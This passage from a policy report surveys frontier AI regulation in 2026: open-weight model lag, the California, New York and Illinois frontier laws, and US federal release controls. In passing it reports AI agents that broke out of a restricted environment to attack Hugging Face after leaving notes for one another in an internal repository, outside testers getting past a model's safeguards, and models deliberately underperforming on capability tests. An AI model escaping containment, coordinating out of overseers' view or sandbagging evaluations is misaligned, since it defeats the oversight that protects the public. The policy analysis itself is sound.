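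Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far models whose weights anyone can download lag behind closed ones, counting from the first day a publicly available closed model reached the same score on an index of AI progress. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out. No open-weight model had surpassed it by 3 December, so the gap had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Several earlier flagship models had been between two and six months behind at release, including Llama 3.1 405B at 71 days and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at 130. Using its own index, Epoch AI found an average gap of four months since January 2026.

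The gap is longer for hacking. According to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, GLM-5.3 from Z.ai, scored about as well as the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) got a similar result with an older version of GLM and a DeepSeek model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

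These estimates compare public releases. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the time between a new ability appearing in a laboratory and reaching a downloadable model could be longer. Entity-based duties would help most in the period before a model's release. If OpenAI had to report a new hacking ability as soon as it found one, the government and software companies could start preparing before the release, and would then have perhaps another half a year before anyone could download a comparable model.

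Half a year's warning is useful only if people act on it, and models that far behind the frontier can already do harm. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) describes a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 received security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model used the fixes to work out how to attack the unrepaired browser, and produced working attacks on six versions for roughly $1,000 each. Regulating developers who spend above a threshold would not stop a criminal from running that model on rented chips, wherever the threshold was set.

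Ball and Ramakrishnan largely accept this. They write that if highly dangerous abilities became common, rules for the largest developers might no longer be enough, but would still be necessary because the most advanced systems would pose their own dangers. A lower threshold could cover the next group of companies if that group was small. If it was not, governments might consider restricting who may possess powerful models, which Ball and Ramakrishnan regard as a serious threat to personal liberty.

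They are more confident about strengthening the likely targets, by investing heavily in public money to protect critical infrastructure and by using frontier models to find and repair weaknesses. In the Firefox case, that would mean delivering each fix to users before an attacker had time to study it. This defence would work equally well whether the attacker used a model from Moonshot, Z.ai or OpenAI.

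## The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois

Three American states have passed laws for frontier developers, each combining a compute threshold with a measure of company size. Governor Newsom signed California's Senate Bill 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. New York and Illinois then copied most of SB 53.

### The California report

In the month of the veto, Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment how the state should govern generative AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which their group published in June 2025, starts from what it calls an evidence dilemma. Rules made early may turn out to be useless, but a government that waits for proof may be unprepared for a sudden jump in AI's abilities. As in Collingridge's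 dilemma, the difficulty is missing knowledge, and the report recommends laws that would produce it.

They summed up the approach as "trust but verify". Developers know the technology best, so the state should draw on their expertise, but it should also make them publish what they do and let outsiders check it. Their cautionary examples are tobacco companies, which suppressed independent research, and oil companies, which publicly misrepresented climate risks described in their own internal documents. Disclosure would be fairly cheap, because developers already produce most of the information for their own use.

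The evidence of danger had grown since the veto. Bommasani and colleagues cite a finding that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists. They also note that Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

They called thresholds an imperfect but necessary way to decide whom a law should cover. A threshold gives a yes or no, though most risks vary continuously, and it relies on whatever people can measure. They compared four kinds of measure: the company's size, the cost of training (including compute), the model's test results, and its impact, such as the number of users. They concluded that training compute should not be the only criterion. They also advised against ordinary measures of company size, because a small company such as DeepSeek can build a very influential model, while a huge company in another industry may only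 be experimenting with AI. Test results and impact fit the purpose better, but nobody knows them until after training or release.

SB 53 uses compute and revenue, one measure from each of the two groups that had drawn warnings. Combining them solves one of the problems, because a supermarket chain with billions in revenue is not covered if it has never trained a model with 10^26 operations. But a small company with a very capable model is still exempt from the main duties.

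### What SB 53 requires

State Senator Scott Wiener, who had also written SB 1047, expanded an existing bill into a transparency measure three weeks after the report came out, according to his announcement, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Newsom signed it 82 days after the announcement, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Enactment took almost nine months by the official record, which counts from January 2025, when the bill came before the legislature in a narrower form.

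California's SB 53, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The compute total includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so it still counts the compute that developers shift to post-training. The text does not mention compute used to generate synthetic data.

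Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a new frontier model, notify the state of critical safety incidents, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A large frontier developer must also:

- write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document describing how it manages catastrophic risk
- summarise its risk assessments in each release report, including their results and how far outside evaluators took part
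- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from its internal use of its models, normally every three months

"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded human control. The criminal gang's $700 million blackout would have counted as a critical harm under SB 1047, but it falls outside this definition for two independent reasons: the damage is too small, and people directed the attack.

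The framework that SB 53 requires must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides whether a model's abilities are dangerous, how it protects unreleased weights, and what it does about models that circumvent oversight during internal use. SB 53 therefore covers work before release, which the EU and Chinese rules mostly leave out.

The law is still only partly entity-based. A company's duties depend on its revenue, but the models they apply to are determined by compute. If a large developer builds a small model with the same dangerous abilities as its flagship, the framework does not have to cover the small one. Ball and Ramakrishnan's hybrid proposal would have covered both.

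#### Whistleblowers and penalties

SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing employees who warn the authorities or their managers about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Bommasani and colleagues had pointed out that a company can do something dangerous that breaks its own safety policy without breaking any law. SB 53 closes this gap for large developers by making it illegal for them to break their own frameworks, so an employee who reports a skipped safety test is protected.

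The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for this narrow scope. An engineer in another department who notices the skipped test has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

Only California's attorney general can sue for a penalty under SB 53, and the maximum is $1 million per violation. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $1 million every eight minutes. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so a company with a frontier model and $400 million in revenue has duties under the law but faces no fine.

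#### The yearly review

By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, how simple the definition is, and whether outsiders can verify it. These criteria are close to the three practical tests in the California report.

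The department can only recommend changes to California's definitions, and the legislature must pass a new law to make them. The European Commission can change the AI Act's threshold itself, which is faster in theory, but it does not appear to have used this power, and California's legislature acts quickly when it wants to.

### How New York's RAISE Act changed

The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which New York's legislature passed in June 2025, was much closer to SB 1047. The bill, reproduced in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), covered companies that had trained a frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on computation for such models. It defined a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train.

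The act also covered models made by knowledge distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a larger one's output, if the computation cost more than $5 million. At $1.80 per chip-hour, that sum buys about 4 × 10^24 operations, a twenty-fifth of the main threshold. The provision addressed one of the weaknesses Hooker had pointed out in compute thresholds.

The passed version also barred developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required them to keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat their tests.

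Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025, but only after legislators agreed to change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendment, which Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, repealed the whole text and replaced it with one modelled on California's law. According to Alston & Bird, the original was due to take effect eight days earlier, on 19 March.

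The amended act (New York State Senate, 2026) uses California's definitions and no longer covers distilled models. It drops the ban on unreasonably risky deployment and cuts the maximum penalties to a tenth of the original. It is stricter than SB 53 in a few ways. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, rather than SB 53's 15 days, and describe "in detail" how they handle each subject in their frameworks. Large developers must file a statement of their ownership and contacts with a new office in the Department of Financial Services and share the cost of running it.

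That office can also issue rules, including new reporting duties, so New York can ask developers for information about a new kind of danger without waiting for its legislature. This gives the act a better chance than SB 53 of keeping up with AI.

### Audits in Illinois

Illinois governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 on 6 July 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* dates the bill's introduction to January 2025, more than 17 months earlier, but legislators probably moved the AI text into it later. BillTrack50's *IL SB0315* lists the bill under the vague title "Business-Tech", and BillTrack50's *IL SB3312* describes a separate bill, introduced in February 2026, with the name and much of the content of the final act. Five months is therefore the more realistic estimate of how long the AI text took to become law.

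The Illinois General Assembly's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, repeats California's definitions and adds the first American requirement for yearly independent audits of frontier developers. A large frontier developer must hire an auditor with proven expertise. It cannot have a financial interest in the auditor or make payment depend on the result. The auditor sees the unredacted documents and reports on whether the company has substantially complied and how good its internal controls are. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

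The table compares the three laws and the version of the RAISE Act that New York replaced. The Illinois penalties come from Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as passed | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025 | 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| Applies from | 1 January 2026 | 19 March 2026 (planned) | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits a year later |
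| Trigger for the main duties | A model above 10^26 FLOP and yearly revenue above $500 million | A model above 10^26 FLOP that cost over $100 million, and over $100 million spent on such models in total | Same as California | Same as California |
| Distilled models below 10^26 FLOP | Not covered | Covered above $5 million | Not covered | Not covered |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger |
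| Ban on unreasonably risky deployment | No | Yes | No | No |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower rules | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

### Frameworks that companies write themselves

All three laws leave the technical content to developers, which should help the laws stay relevant as AI changes. None of them specifies a test, a score or a method of securing a server. If developers discover next year that their models have a dangerous capability that no legislator anticipated, a company can add a test for it to its framework within days and is then legally required to run that test. SB 53 requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

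The same freedom lets a company weaken its framework. Suppose a large developer has promised in its framework that, before each release, two outside teams will test whether the new model could help someone make biological weapons. A competitor is about to launch, and outside testing takes six weeks. Releasing the model without the tests would violate SB 53, but the developer can comply by first changing the framework to require one week of internal testing, provided that it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The public might learn of the change only after the release.

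Developers also have a reason to make vague promises. A company that commits to a particular test can break the law by skipping it, but it faces much less legal risk if it commits only to "appropriate" testing. SB 53 requires only that a framework describe how the developer "approaches" each subject, not that the approach be adequate.

Like SB 53, SB 1047 would have let developers write their own safety plans, but it would also have required them to take reasonable care. SB 53 holds a company only to its own promises. The Illinois audit has the same limit, because the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law and followed its own framework, so a company with a poor framework could pass every year.

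Bommasani and colleagues anticipated part of this objection, which some scholars call "transparency washing". They replied that public disclosure lets journalists, researchers and governments pressure companies, and recommended a concrete plan for using what developers disclose. Publication also helps the next legislature see which frameworks are weak. This is a good defence of SB 53 as a first step, but pressure works slowly, and a company racing to release a model may accept some bad publicity.

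Newsom has since moved towards the critics. In November 2026 his administration recommended that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). The state would also gain the power to order an emergency shutdown and limit recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor. Newsom had already signed two laws that prepare for outside checks: SB 813, on organisations that verify AI systems, and AB 1405, on a state registry of AI auditors. Mandatory baseline standards would make the law more demanding, but someone would have to keep them up to date.

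### The first year of SB 53

According to the legislature's findings, the major developers had already published safety frameworks voluntarily before SB 53, though not all reported enough. For these companies, the law mainly made publishing a framework compulsory and their promises enforceable.

The number of incidents developers have reported is not yet public. The reports are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services is due to publish anonymised summaries of them, and the attorney general is due to publish summaries of whistleblower reports.

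The best-known incident of the year apparently did not qualify. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports the state's position that the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. The law does cover unreleased models, so it avoids the difficulty that the EU has with this case. The obstacle is its definition of a critical safety incident, which has four parts:

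- **Stolen or altered weights**, but only if someone dies or is injured as a result.
- **Catastrophic harm**, which means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage.
- **Loss of control** of a model, again only if it causes death or injury.
- **Deception**, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour do not count.

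The incident at Hugging Face caused no known injuries and far less than $1 billion in damage. The fourth category arguably applies, since the test was designed to measure hacking and not deception, but breaking out of a restricted environment is not necessarily deceptive. The first category is stranger still, because a developer would have no duty under SB 53 to report that a foreign government had stolen a frontier model's weights if nobody was hurt.

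The RAISE Act as passed would probably have covered the attack. Its "safety incidents" included a frontier model acting on its own without a user's request and a critical failure of technical controls, if either gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even without injury. If New York had kept that text and its start date, the duty would have been in force four months before the attack, and it would have applied if the model met the cost threshold and had some connection with the state.

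California's narrow definition follows the advice of Bommasani and colleagues, who warned that overly broad criteria can bury important reports among trivial ones. They recommended starting with a tightly defined set of harms and revising it often, and suggested that agencies could be given the power to widen it. The legislature adopted a narrow definition but did not give the Office of Emergency Services that power. The yearly review covers only the definitions of models and developers, so it does not provide a way to widen this one either.

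On 7 December 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced Assembly Bill 1. Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026), a story from the news organisation CalMatters, reports that the bill would lower the threshold for catastrophic risk from 50 deaths or serious injuries to one and require companies to report incidents like the one at Hugging Face. Bauer-Kahan's office considers it unclear whether any of the year's incidents were reportable. The story mentions no penalty under SB 53, though that is weak evidence that the attorney general has never sought one.

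Andrew Doris of the Secure AI Project, which supports AB 1, thinks SB 53 may have made Californians "somewhat safer, but certainly not safe". *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, is more favourable. It describes the law as a critical first step, although it too calls for the government to receive enough information about serious incidents. Several of its writers, including Singer and Cuéllar, worked on the California report, so they are partly assessing their own plan.

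Bauer-Kahan blames the speed of the technology, saying that models "move faster than we expected". That explains why the gap mattered so soon, but not why it existed, since New York's legislators had, thirteen months before the attack, passed wording that would probably have avoided it. SB 53's compute threshold, the part of the law most exposed to technical change, does not seem to have caused the problem.

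### The federal attempt to override state laws

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence", on 11 December 2025. It created the Justice Department task force that challenges state AI laws in court, and told the Commerce Department to identify state laws it considered too burdensome, including any that might force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. A developer could make that complaint about SB 53. But as Bommasani and colleagues point out, courts are more likely to uphold disclosure requirements that concern plain facts and are not unduly burdensome. An assessment of catastrophic risk involves more judgment than a plain fact such as a release date.

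An executive order cannot repeal a state law. A court has to strike the law down, or Congress has to preempt it, meaning override it with federal law. The order therefore also called for a draft federal statute, and in March 2026 the White House published a framework for one that would bar states from regulating the development of AI models. Congress has not enacted such a statute.

Such a ban would most threaten the laws of California, New York and Illinois, because they regulate how developers test, secure and internally use their models. A state law on how employers use hiring software would be at less risk from this provision, although the administration has attacked Colorado's on other grounds.

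The main argument for preemption is that a developer trains a model once and sells it in every state, so fifty sets of rules would be wasteful and the strictest state could set the rules for the whole country. So far the three laws give this argument little support, because they share the same compute threshold, revenue threshold and definition of catastrophic risk. A company that reports incidents within New York's 72 hours also meets California's deadline. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the result as a de facto national standard. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026). The argument would be stronger if California passed AB 1 and the other two states did not follow.

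The states have also prepared for a federal replacement. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and California and New York can let developers report incidents under an equivalent federal system. Illinois accepts a federal system only if it also requires independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster. But a federal statute that barred state rules on development without replacing them would end the duty to publish a framework and follow it.

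## US federal control of model releases in 2026

The Trump administration began to control the release of new models while Congress was still debating a national AI statute. On 2 June 2026 the president signed an order inviting developers to show the government their most capable models before release. Ten days later the Commerce Department used a different power to make Anthropic withdraw two models the company had released that week.

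The administration was worried about hacking. In April, Anthropic had announced that its model Mythos was exceptionally good at it. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes how officials who had spent months dismissing national security risks from AI then changed their tone.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump signs Executive Order 14409 |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
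| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreigners from using both models, and Anthropic withdraws them for everyone |
| 26 June | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access to its models |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public |
| 1 August | Deadline for the voluntary framework, which the White House says it met |
| 4 August | Officials go through the framework with selected companies |

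### The text of the order

Most of Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is about defending computer networks. Only section 3 concerns the release of models, and it gave agencies 60 days for two tasks.

The first was to develop secret tests of how well AI models can hack, and to decide what result makes a model a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American electronic intelligence, makes that decision after consulting other officials.

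The second task was to design a voluntary framework with developers. The framework lets a company ask whether a model it is developing is covered, give the government access to the model for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners" that will get early access to it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), these partners could include companies that run critical infrastructure.

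The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, though news reports usually describe them as a period before public release. If a developer gives a model to partners on 1 September and to the public on 1 October, the government could have it from 2 August. An earlier draft allowed 90 days. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* reports that industry representatives had argued that the longer period would slow their releases. The White House had called off a signing in late May after inviting leading AI executives, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026).

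Section 3 of the order states that nothing in that section authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing models. This limit applies only to section 3. Section 5 preserves any powers agencies already have under other laws, and the Commerce Department soon used one of them.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic received the department's letter at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The letter required Anthropic to cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and on its own staff. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

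Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, has strong safeguards, including classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking attempts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic had given it only to a few partners for defensive security work.

The letter did not explain the danger in detail. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the concern to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got around Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify flaws in software. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Many weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same code, including its small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7.

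If that is right, almost everything the ban kept from attackers was available to them elsewhere. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the government has offered little to rebut it.

While the models were offline, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. The government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls four days later, after Fable 5 had been unavailable for 19 days. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change.

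The legal basis was probably the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the act lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for a particular activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Officials have often sent such letters to stop sales of chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Before the Anthropic directive, they had never used one to bar all non-Americans from a product previously free of export controls.

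### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June, after showing it to officials for about a month. The company had thought it might have to stagger the release but had not expected the government to approve each customer and limit the number to around 20, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that Lutnick discussed the model with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, two days before the release.

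OpenAI said it had accepted the limit at the government's request, but that such a process should not become "the long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from people who defend computer networks, and others. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, ran further tests while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions. The public release followed on 9 July, thirteen days after the limited one.

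### The unpublished framework

The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was complete but refused to publish it. The order classifies the hacking tests and the threshold for a model to be covered, but not the framework itself. An official told Axios that its unclassified status "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", as quoted in *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft.

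The public knows about the framework from people who attended the briefings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a national security risk, but does not define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Sources in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) say that these abilities are in cybersecurity and hacking, that officials judge them by benchmark performance, and that American open-weight models are exempt. The sources expected the framework to affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and thought that Meta and SpaceX might escape it.

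During the review, the developer must keep the model in a high-security environment, log who uses it and limit its own employees' access. That goes further than the EU's rules, which barely cover companies' use of unreleased models. But officials asked for models that are nearly ready to launch, so the restrictions apply only late in development. OpenAI's own researchers traced the July attack on Hugging Face to early May, when agents struggling with security tasks began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). A review shortly before release would have come too late to catch that.

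### Capability triggers

The framework is a model-based rule, but it is triggered by a model's capabilities rather than the amount of computation used to train it. These two kinds of trigger have different weaknesses.

| | Capability | Training compute | Company size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | Models that do well on tests of a particular danger, however cheap they were to train | Models that took a lot of computation, dangerous or not | All the relevant work of a large developer |
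| Misses | Dangers that nobody tests for | Dangerous models that were cheap to train | Small companies with dangerous models |
| Who measures it | Expert testers, here at the NSA | The developer, whose cloud provider can confirm the figure | Accountants |
| When the developer knows | Once training is well under way | Before training | Usually before the year's work begins |
| How to avoid it | Don't look for the ability, or make the model do badly on the test | Train just below the threshold | Split the company or relabel its research |

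A capability trigger handles the main weakness of compute thresholds well, because it would cover a small model trained intensively on hacking but not a huge translation model. However, somebody has to run good tests and keep writing new ones as models pass the old ones. The order also limits the tests to hacking, so a model that could help someone design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not be covered.

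Keeping the tests secret makes them harder to cheat, since a developer cannot easily train a model to fail questions the developer has never seen. It also means the developer cannot predict the result. The order allows officials to share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so officials decide whether to share them.

Another difficulty is that "state-of-the-art" is relative. Suppose the best model scores 60 on a hacking test this summer, and officials conclude that a model at that level could do serious damage. A year later the best models score 80. A new closed model that scores 62 is no longer state-of-the-art and may need no review, although it can hack as well as the one that alarmed officials. A fixed threshold of 60 would still cover it, along with a growing number of other models. A relative threshold suits a government that wants an early look at new abilities, but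 it does little to keep known ones out of the wrong hands. Because the threshold is classified, outsiders cannot tell how the NSA has resolved this.

The order refers only to the abilities of "AI models", so it is also unclear whether the NSA should test a model with or without its safeguards. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. If the NSA tested them without safeguards, they would get the same score, and a company would gain nothing from protecting the public version well. If it tested them with safeguards, Fable 5 might not be covered until someone found a way around its classifiers.

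#### The exemption for open models

The exemption for open-weight models is the hardest part of the framework to justify on security grounds. A developer can switch off a closed model within hours, as Anthropic showed on 12 June, but nobody can recall published weights. Developers can therefore avoid a review by choosing the one kind of release that they cannot undo. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) warns that the distinction will get harder to defend if open models approach the hacking abilities of closed ones. Epoch AI estimates that open models were only six to seven months behind closed ones in October.

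However, anyone can examine an open model, and a voluntary American review could not have stopped Moonshot or DeepSeek from publishing weights in China. Few companies would give up the income from a closed model just to avoid 30 days of tests. Nolan found people who think the exemption for open models could hurt the American companies that make them, because customers may prefer a closed product that looks "government-approved".

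### Whether this is licensing

Licensing requires a company to get permission before it acts. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Adam Conner of the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the administration's steps together amount to licensing, though no single step does. The administration decides what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. Conner thinks nobody had to threaten OpenAI, because it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, also describes a "de facto licensing regime" and expects it to be more arbitrary than the Biden administration's approach, which only required developers to report.

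Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light" for GPT-5.6. A White House official denied this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies".

The denial is accurate about the June order, since a developer may legally decline the review. But it is hard to accept as a description of June 2026, when Anthropic could not lawfully offer its model to most of the world until the Commerce Department relented, and OpenAI sold its model only to customers officials had approved. Industry executives told Ramkumar that skipping the voluntary review would be risky, particularly if someone later raised a safety concern.

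Conner goes too far, though, in describing the export controls as a punishment for companies that do not comply. Anthropic says it worked with the government for weeks before the launch to test Fable 5's safeguards, yet this cooperation did not prevent the ban. Such a ban is arguably worse for developers than a licence, which normally comes with published criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal.

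### What the speed achieved and what it cost

The administration issued an order about two months after Mythos was announced and finished the framework after about four. Unlike the EU, it did not wait for technical standards, and the NSA can move its threshold whenever models improve. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) takes the instruction to "develop and maintain" the tests as a sign that they are meant to change with the frontier. On speed alone, this case clearly shows that a government can keep up with AI developers.

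The gain in safety is much harder to see. The known results are one better classifier, thirteen more days of testing for GPT-5.6, and promises from Anthropic to give officials earlier access and more computing power for their own tests. The secret tests may have found dangers that developers then fixed, but the public has no way to know. The Congressional Research Service adds that a voluntary scheme will leave gaps if big developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or 30 days is too short to find the problems.

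#### Secrecy

There is a good case for keeping test questions secret, and perhaps the exact score that makes a model covered, but not for withholding an unclassified document about who must do what and when. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group that wants enforceable federal rules, said, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Semafor reports that the group and the Center for Democracy and Technology led a letter in which more than two dozen organisations from left and right asked the White House to publish the document.

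Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and then sued four agencies. Its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) argues that the records' value is "measured in weeks" because new models constantly pass through the review. The two sides reached an agreement in September. By November, the request had taken longer than writing the framework. That month the administration declined to produce key documents despite the agreement, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports.

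#### Unequal treatment

The government gave Anthropic an order but only made a request of OpenAI, although Anthropic found that OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5 could do everything described in the Amazon report. Just Security notes that some observers suspected a grudge, because the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February. A more innocent explanation is that officials had a report about Fable 5 but none about GPT-5.6, and that OpenAI had let them see its model early. The limits on OpenAI two weeks later also suggest that Anthropic was not the only target. But without published criteria, neither the government nor a company can prove whether the two were treated alike.

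Smaller companies have a different complaint. Nolan's source said that officials went through the framework with only a handful of firms, and the others do not know whether their next model will qualify. Conner imagines a worse case, in which an administration secretly names its own party's national committee a trusted partner before an election and leaves out the other party's.

#### Courts and planning

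Judges have little opportunity to review these federal controls. Heath (2026) argues in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* that the June order relies on broad executive discretion and bypasses ordinary rulemaking. The order states that it creates no rights anyone can enforce in court, and a company that has agreed to a request has no command to challenge. Chinese developers are in a similar position when officials keep asking for changes to a chatbot instead of rejecting it. Anthropic did receive a command, but the export-control statute exempts most decisions made under it from the usual law on court review of agencies. A lawsuit would also probably have taken longer than the 19 days Anthropic spent negotiating.

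Companies face uncertainty about more than release dates. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need to check their users' nationalities. A hospital or bank that builds a service on a frontier model now also has to plan for losing access suddenly. Anthropic objected that if a narrow way around the safeguards were enough to recall a model, no frontier developer could release one, because every safeguard in the industry has such weaknesses.

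### Proposals for a statute

Most of these problems arise because the federal government is acting without a statute. Congress has several proposals for one, which differ on whom the law should cover and who, if anyone, could stop a release.

Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published the *Great American AI Act* as a discussion draft in June. It resembles the state laws on frontier developers. Roll Call (2026) reports that its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, which would have to publish safety frameworks. The draft also provides for incident reports, whistleblower protection and independent verification, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The sanction for a violation would be a civil penalty, and developers' main duties would expire after three years, as DLA Piper's *US Federal* explains. The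 expiry date would force Congress to revisit the rules, but it could also leave nothing in their place. Bullock calls the draft the best federal framework so far, but harmful on balance because it would override so many state laws.

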